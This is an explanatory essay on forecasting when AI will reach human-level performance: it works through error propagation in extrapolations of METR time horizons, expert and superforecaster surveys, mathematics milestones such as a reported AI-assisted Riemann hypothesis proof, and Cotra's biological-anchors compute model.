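# How uncertainty about the pace of AI progress affects forecasts of human-level performance

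## How a measured rate of progress becomes a forecast date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of performance. Most timelines are made by measuring how fast AI systems have been improving at something, estimating how much further they have to improve, and extending the trend until it reaches the stated level. A good timeline gives a probability distribution over dates, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

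Calculating a forecast date from a measured rate of progress is easy, but the measurements are poor, and modest errors in them shift the date by years.

### Human-level at what, and next to whom?

Human-level performance means doing a stated task as well as a stated group of people under stated conditions. A forecast needs all three to be definite. The comparison group alone can matter a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take skilled professionals. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but no prior context for each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task on this scale is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project would probably need less time, so a system that matches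 the freelancer may still be well behind that person.

In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser proposed a definition of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations in US labor statistics, after six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggested different thresholds for other purposes. For studying effects on the job market, he suggested 70% of occupations, up to a year of training and a cost no higher than the worker's. For studying the danger of losing control of AI, he suggested a handful of occupations such as AI research and computer security, a worker at the 90th percentile, and no limit on cost. Machines could meet these definitions at widely separated dates, and Muehlhauser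 found that published forecasts rarely made clear which kind of milestone they were predicting. He also noted that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation required, it will probably be far beyond that level at many of the others.

Survey forecasts depend heavily on how human-level performance is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of this 69-year gap is real, because companies must buy and install the machines after they are built. When American factories adopted electricity, the productivity gains lagged by two to four decades. But the review also reports that rewording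 a question without changing the definition moves the answers by 10 to 15 years, and that part of the gap is noise.

### The arrival formula

Once a forecaster has chosen a target, the rest is short. Write *L* for the present level of performance, *L\** for the level to reach and *D* for the doubling time, the time that the level takes to double. Then:

time to arrival = log₂(*L\** / *L*) × *D*

The number of doublings needed to reach the target is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target level to the present level. If the target is 128 times the present level, seven doublings are needed, because 2⁷ = 128. At six months per doubling, the forecast date is 42 months away.

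In January 2026, the best system METR had measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person five hours. METR calls this length the system's time horizon. The longest time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a trend that would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she started from that figure, allowed for signs that progress had sped up, and forecast a median of 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she called that forecast much too conservative. A model released in February had a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than a doubling in two and a half months, and her new guess for December was over 100 hours.

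Five things can go wrong in a calculation of this kind:

- the present level, *L*;
- the rate, *D*;
- the shape of the curve, since the formula holds only if *D* stays constant;
- the target, *L\**;
- the transfer from a test to real work, which appears nowhere in the formula.

The survey answers above are a case of error in the target. The other four need more explanation.

### Errors in the level and the rate

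Forecasters usually measure the present level of AI with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Once scores stop rising, forecasters can't use them to measure the rate of progress. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and Sarma and colleagues note that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s.

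As a benchmark nears saturation, the confidence interval around a model's score, meaning the range of values that the data and the statistical model leave plausible, usually at 95%, becomes very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the February model in Cotra's account, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's collection had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. At six months per doubling, the uncertainty in this single measurement corresponds to 22 months of progress.

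By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November, with longer tasks added, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

If the estimate of the current level is off by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, however far away the target is. An error in the doubling time moves the date further for more distant targets, because it is repeated with every doubling. If the doubling time is about six months, a 10% error moves the date by about four months for a target seven doublings away and by about a year for one twenty doublings away.

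METR treats its human completion times as exact, though some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the estimated time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in completion times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about seven months of progress if they double every six months. The reanalysis could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

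The 10% error covers only the human times, and the forecaster also has to choose which years to fit. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. At those rates, seven doublings would take 31, 43 or 48 months. The shorter doubling time for 2025 may reflect a real change of pace, or it may be based on too few models to tell.

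A revised rate can quickly move a forecast by years. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this earliest in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of the forecasters now thought it likely in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. In the invented example, if the historical doubling time is six months, the same range shortens the forecast from 42 months to 32 at 1.3 times the historical rate and to 14 at 3 times.

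### The 42-month example in full

Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that the true arrival time is within a factor of 1.5 of 42 months, or between 28 and 63 months. The errors in the formula multiply, so a natural choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln(1.5) / 1.645, or 0.247.

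The chance of arrival within 24 months is about 1%. The median is 42 months, and the logarithm of 24/42 is −0.56, which puts 24 months 2.27 standard deviations below the median on a log scale.

Now make the forecaster less sure. Suppose the factor of 1.5 covered only the doubling time, and the size of the gap is uncertain by another factor of 1.5. If both errors run in the same direction, the combined factor is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The standard deviation doubles to 0.493, and 24 months is now only 1.14 standard deviations below the median. The chance of arrival by then is about 13%. (If the two errors were independent they would partly cancel. The factor would be 1.77 and the chance about 5%.)

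| | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 42 months | 42 months |
| 90% range | 28 to 63 months | 19 to 94.5 months |
| Chance of arrival within 24 months | 1% | 13% |
| Chance of arrival after 73.5 months | 1% | 13% |
| Mean | 43 months | 47 months |

Two people could both give a median forecast of 42 months, yet differ by a factor of more than ten in the probability they assign to human-level performance within the next two years.

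Greater uncertainty lengthens both tails of the forecast, so it doesn't make AI likely to come sooner. The early end of the range moves from 28 months to 19, and the late end moves further, from 63 to 94.5, which makes the mean later. The chance of arrival within 24 months and the chance of arrival after 73.5 months both rise from 1% to 13%, because the two dates differ from the median by the same ratio. Whether a planner should care more about the early tail than the late one depends on the consequences of each kind of surprise, which the distribution doesn't describe.

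A factor of 2.25 is not especially wide for this field. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years, a factor of about 3.5 on either side of the middle. Forecasts that combine more estimates have more sources of error. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the annual growth in effective computing power by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. They warn that the uncertainties multiply along with the rates, and that under fast growth the median may be of little use for making decisions.

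### Three curves through the same points

Everything so far assumes a constant doubling time. Past data seldom establish that.

Suppose the last four doublings took 9.1, 8.2, 7.4 and 6.7 months. One forecaster sees scatter around a constant, uses the average of 7.9 months, and expects the next seven doublings to take 55 months. Another sees each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before and expects the next seven to take 31 months. Both readings are defensible when the data come from a few irregular model releases, each measured to within a factor of about two. If the acceleration continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into the next 60 months. Genewein and colleagues discuss this kind of growth, which mathematicians call hyperbolic, as a possible result of AI systems speeding up AI research. They add that frictions in finite systems normally slow growth long before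 it becomes infinite.

A plateau is even harder to rule out. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, starts out as an exponential and bends toward a ceiling. The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so a system at 1% of the ceiling is only 1% below the exponential, and no benchmark could detect a difference that small. With six-month doublings and a target of 128 times the present level, a ceiling at 200 times the present level means reaching the target in about 51 months instead of 42. If the ceiling is at 100 times the present level, the system never reaches the target. The past data look the same in both cases. METR gives this as a reason for distrusting logistic fits to its own measurements, since tiny differences in data from the early part of the curve produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

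METR had reported that any bend in its growth curve lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, nevertheless fitted a logistic curve to METR's data. They found an inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, on June 6, 2025, eight months before they wrote. Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But the comparison favors their curve because they chose it to minimize error in the task lengths themselves, while METR minimized error in the logarithms, and because it has an extra parameter. They acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair.

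A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one left room for only one more doubling after June 2025. GPT-5, released that August, managed tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which puts the ceiling somewhere under five hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was very wide, but even its lower bound, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable, but the new result still contradicts the simple plateau.

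Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which progress is a product of S-curves, one for each underlying technology. It has one curve for basic language models and another for "reasoning", the training of models to work through a problem in steps. They proved that such a product can grow exponentially as long as new curves keep taking over from old ones, and that it flattens after growth in the last curve slows. On this view, a steady exponential is a series of separate breakthroughs, and extending it assumes that another will follow. When fitted to the data, the model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

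The leveling off has not shown up on tasks METR can score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November update. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026 but does little to rule out a later one, for the same reason that earlier data could not rule out the mid-2026 one. Ge and colleagues had themselves said that data alone could not settle the question.

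Doublings may also not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A doubling time measured while systems are improving within the easier range will be too short for forecasting progress beyond it.

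### From the test to the work

Even if the level, the rate and the shape were all exactly right, the forecast would only predict performance on a test. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to check the result. Most jobs involve other people and have no such program. METR found that AI systems did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

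Companies have begun to measure how AI performs in actual research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of AI agents in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's report on the results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to performance on any one of them.

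*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the length of task that benchmarks suggest leading models can complete 80% of the time with the length that OpenAI and Google observed inside their own companies. The benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or two and a half years at six months each, which is far more than the seven months that came from doubtful human times. The ratio is rough and probably mixes several errors, because the benchmark side is estimated from the models' scores on other tests and the companies' tasks are of a different kind. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If so, forecasters can't correct for it by simply adding two and a half years, because the doubling time from the benchmark is the wrong one to use for actual work.

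This pushes dates later, but transfer can also fail in the other direction, when a forecaster assumes that AI will stay good at the same sort of task. The formula counts doublings from the present level, so that level must be above zero, and the formula gives no date for a task that no system can do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI already does to some degree and badly for the rest. He illustrates this with a table that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016, showing what AI could and could not do. The table doesn't include programming or mathematics, and someone extending that year's trends would have had no rate, and therefore no date, for either.

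## Mathematics: what experts expected and what happened

A forecaster who has no trend to extend can still ask experts for their judgment. Since 2016, research teams have asked machine-learning researchers in four large surveys when they expected human-level AI. The 2023 survey also covered research mathematics, and AI systems have since done much of what its respondents thought was decades away.

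### Four surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences and received 352 replies. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point at which machines, without human help, can do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. This is a stricter standard than the one Muehlhauser gave the same name. A second question concerned the date of full automation of labor, when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

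*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2016 answers with those from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the people contacted. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, who each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The table shows the years in which the average reaches 50%.

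| Survey | Answers on "every task" | Even chance by | Answers on "all occupations" | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 97 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 202 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 774 | 2116 |

The expected date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed far less. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Assuming faster progress would produce roughly this pattern, because it brings distant dates forward by more years than near ones.

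The gap between the two columns of dates is harder to explain. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of it to the time companies need to buy and install machines, but both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so that explanation works only for respondents who ignored it. Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations but don't know which is right. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have led people to think of obstacles. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have had physical work in mind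 for occupations but not for tasks.

The format of the question strongly affected the answers. Half of the respondents saw a probability and supplied a year, while the other half saw a year and supplied a probability. The first group's even-chance date for machines doing every task better than humans was 17 years away, or about 2040, and the second group's was 34 years away, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers.

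In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 296 researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, almost the same date as for the stricter target in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The team also repeated the 2016 question, in its original wording, with people who had answered it then, and could match the answers of 49 of them. As a group, these people had moved their date from 2062 to 2076. The sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the large revision that followed.

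The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

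The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the date by which the chance reaches 50% is between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047, also assuming the panel agrees before 2100.

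The panel's target leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than "every task", but the panel's date is later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023. This doesn't show that experts now expect slower progress, because the panel includes many people who are not AI researchers, and over the preceding nine months its members had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040.

### The forecasting tournament and the Olympiad

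Surveys take a few minutes and offer no reward for being right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar describes the design in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organizers gave prizes for good explanations and, for questions that would take decades to answer, used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

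Discussion did not bring the AI specialists closer to agreement. On one question, participants forecast when a single system would pass three tests plus a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI specialists grew by 35%. The final median was 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI specialists. Only nine AI specialists answered, so their figures are not very reliable.

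The effort also did not make the answers consistent. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI specialists were asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Their median answer was 15% when the question called this "transformative AI". When the question dropped that label and extended the period to 2100, their median answer was 5%. The longer period includes the shorter one, so the second figure should have been at least as high as the first.

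The tournament also had questions that could be scored within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. Four of these concerned AI performance. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (the 57-subject exam) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students that requires written proofs. AI systems did so in July 2025.

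| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a forecast of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone would not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But all four results surprised them in the same direction. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The questions were not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise every score at once, so the four misses are closer to one large error about the pace of that progress than to four separate errors.

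### From competition problems to open ones

Olympiad contestants have an hour or two to find a solution that is already known, whereas researchers must produce new results. The 2023 survey included two questions about mathematical research, each answered by about 250 people. Respondents expected AI to be able to routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years, or about 2045. They expected it to take 27 years, or until about 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing open problem "without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Among respondents who supplied years for given probabilities, the typical forecast for theorems worthy of top journals was almost the same in 2023 as in 2022, though the small sample could hide a shift of seven years either way.

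LEAP asked about the subject again soon after the Olympiad result, surveying 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between August 18 and September 15, 2025 (LEAP, 2025). This time AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% by 2030. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, but the Forecasting Research Institute found wide disagreement among them. A quarter gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median forecast was December 2035.

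In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on November 20. OpenAI also released 377 mathematical results in October. Most came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

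Also on November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis implies that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* grows no faster than about the square root of *x* multiplied by a logarithm. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. He didn't publish an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

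The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers first confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where specialists had examined it. Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

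The size of the forecasting error again depends on the exact target. The 2023 survey ruled out further human input, and Alpöge had spent months guiding the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started in an easier setting and steered the work toward another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end. On a strict reading, this proof does not meet the survey's target. But the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to try. The 2050 forecast would be about right only if removing the need for Alpöge's kind of guidance took another 24 years, which is hard to believe when most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt.

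The LEAP question allows human help, but Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Clay took seven years to accept the one earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

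His 2% will probably score very well as a forecast, even though the mathematics was done in 2026. The two-year wait for a solution published this autumn ends in late 2028 at the earliest, and a Lean library without a paper may not count as a publication. Some of the panel's low figures for 2030 may reflect the same rules. Anyone who read those figures as estimates of AI's abilities would have underestimated both AI and the experts' judgment.

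### Why the forecasts were late

Forecasters gave recent progress too little weight. In the XPT, some participants argued for early dates because there had been so much progress in the previous decade, and others replied that this relied too much on the recent past. The scores support the first group's argument, at least on AI. Across all subjects, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, since many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

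Mayland's reasoning about the Millennium problems shows why people are reluctant to rely on recent trends. He noted that the problems had been open for roughly a hundred years on average and that only one had been solved. That record is a sensible starting point, but it reflects how fast human mathematicians work, and the question was whether AI would work faster. Mayland gave more weight to a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median.

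A series of revisions in one direction is another sign of giving new evidence too little weight. Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from the website of a book about the dangers of AI, reports that the Metaculus forecast for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Two revisions could be chance, and the page cites them to support a warning, but the forecasts in the 2023 researcher survey also moved earlier.

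Even so, forecasters could not have dated an Olympiad gold just by extending the trends of 2022, because companies changed how they trained their models. In the tournament, teams that expected late dates argued that progress might need new breakthroughs and that developers might run short of training data. They were right that something new was needed, but it came sooner than they expected. Reasoning training, which Ge and colleagues treat as a separate S-curve, was a breakthrough of this kind. In mathematics it also eased the shortage of data, because a program can check a numerical answer or a formal proof, so a company can train a model on a huge number of attempts without paying people to mark them.

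This doesn't explain the cautious answers of September 2025, when reasoning models were already familiar and the Olympiad result was public. The experts still had no measured rate of progress toward open problems. Scores on the older benchmarks were close to their ceilings, and a gold medal shows only whether a system reached a threshold. FrontierMath, a harder benchmark, contains problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. When the interviewer asked Mayland whether progress on such tests was a useful guide to the Millennium problems, he said he didn't know.

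Applying the arrival formula to the Riemann hypothesis shows how little evidence forecasters had. An Olympiad contestant has about an hour and a half for each problem. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians had spent 1,000 working years on the hypothesis, at 2,000 hours a year. The ratio is about 1.3 million, or 20 doublings. At six months per doubling, a proof should follow the Olympiad gold by about ten years, in 2035. If the guess of 1,000 years is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only 20 months. The proof came 16 months after the gold. Alpöge's guidance accounts for some of the difference, but human working time was evidently a poor measure of how hard the problem would be for AI.

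### How far the lesson carries

Anyone who looks back through expert forecasts can find a task that AI achieved earlier than predicted. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks. If the forecast errors were independent and followed a bell curve, with no tendency to be early or late, the task that arrived earliest relative to its forecast would still, on average, be a little over two standard deviations early. Picking that task afterward and calling it typical would make unbiased experts seem to underestimate the pace of progress. Forecasts for driving and radiology predicted progress too soon.

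The Olympiad question is less open to this objection, because the tournament's organizers chose it in 2022, together with the three benchmarks on which AI also exceeded the forecasts. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The participants' caution was therefore specific to AI, or at least to AI on tests with an answer key, rather than a general pessimism about new technology.

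That last qualification matters for other fields because the method that sped up mathematics is harder to use where a reliable check is slow or expensive. In mathematics, a company can score unlimited attempts automatically during training, and volunteers were able to certify a 17-million-line proof in a day. Neither depended on patients, roads or factories. Where work is harder to check, the dates that experts give may be wrong for different reasons. The failure to measure a rate of progress applies more readily to other fields. If a field's tests have saturated and no scale measures progress towards its next milestone, its forecasters have as little to calculate from as the LEAP panel had in 2025, though this doesn't determine whether their forecasts will be too early or too late.

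## Forecasts built on computing power and algorithmic efficiency

When forecasters can't find a usable trend in test scores, they can instead measure what goes into an AI system. One such input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Its standard unit is the FLOP, and it has grown fairly steadily for years. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If more compute reliably produces better models, a forecaster who knows how much compute a human-level system needs can work out when a company will be able to pay for it.

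In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in a draft report on "biological anchors". She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Machines that only assist people could meet this standard, so it is easier to meet than the "every task" standard of the researcher surveys. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the draft, that her estimates were still "very much in flux".

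### From a brain to a date

Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several reasonable readings. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives her central estimate and weight for each reading.

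| Anchor | Training a transformative model takes about as much compute as | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network needs, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network needs with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized network needs, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
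| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized network needs, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Cotra gave most of the probability to the three neural-network anchors, which assume a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain. She estimated how many parameters such a model would have, and then how much training data a model of that size needs. The total training computation also depends on the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is almost immediate when a model is learning to finish sentences, but might take months when it is learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty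 in the report.

Next, she estimated when anyone could afford that much compute. She assumed that its price would halve every 2.5 years until it was a million times cheaper. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Finally, she expected more efficient algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

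Together these assumptions gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The efficiency estimate

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) quotes her section on it at length. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched the accuracy that AlexNet, an influential classifier, had reached in 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

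She then assumed slower progress than this. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, and large groups of researchers had worked directly on improving that score. Nobody could do the same for a transformative model, because none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment, and that some readers would want to assume faster progress instead.

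Those readers would have been closer to Epoch AI's estimates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in December 2022 Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the requirement was halving every nine months. Alexander gives a later Epoch AI figure, a tripling of efficiency every year, which is a halving every 7.6 months. Genewein and colleagues used the same factor of three in their estimate of effective computing power. Cotra's middle value, a halving every 2.5 years, is an improvement of only 32% a year. Over ten years, it makes training 16 times more efficient, compared with 59,000 times if efficiency triples every year.

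### How far one input moves the date

A simplified version of the model shows the effect on the forecast. Cotra's central estimates are around 10³⁵ FLOP, which is 10¹² times the compute used to train GPT-3, or 39.9 doublings. Falling prices add 0.4 doublings a year, rising spending adds 0.5 and better algorithms add 0.4, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, 39.9 doublings would take 30.7 years from 2020, or until about 2051. The close match with her median is partly luck, because this version ignores the faster growth in spending she expected before 2025 and the later slowdown.

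The next table changes only the rate of efficiency gain.

| Whose estimate | Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest | 3.5 years | 2054 |
| Cotra, middle | 2.5 years | 2051 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 16 months | 2044 |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2038 |
| Epoch AI, later figure | 7.6 months | 2036 |

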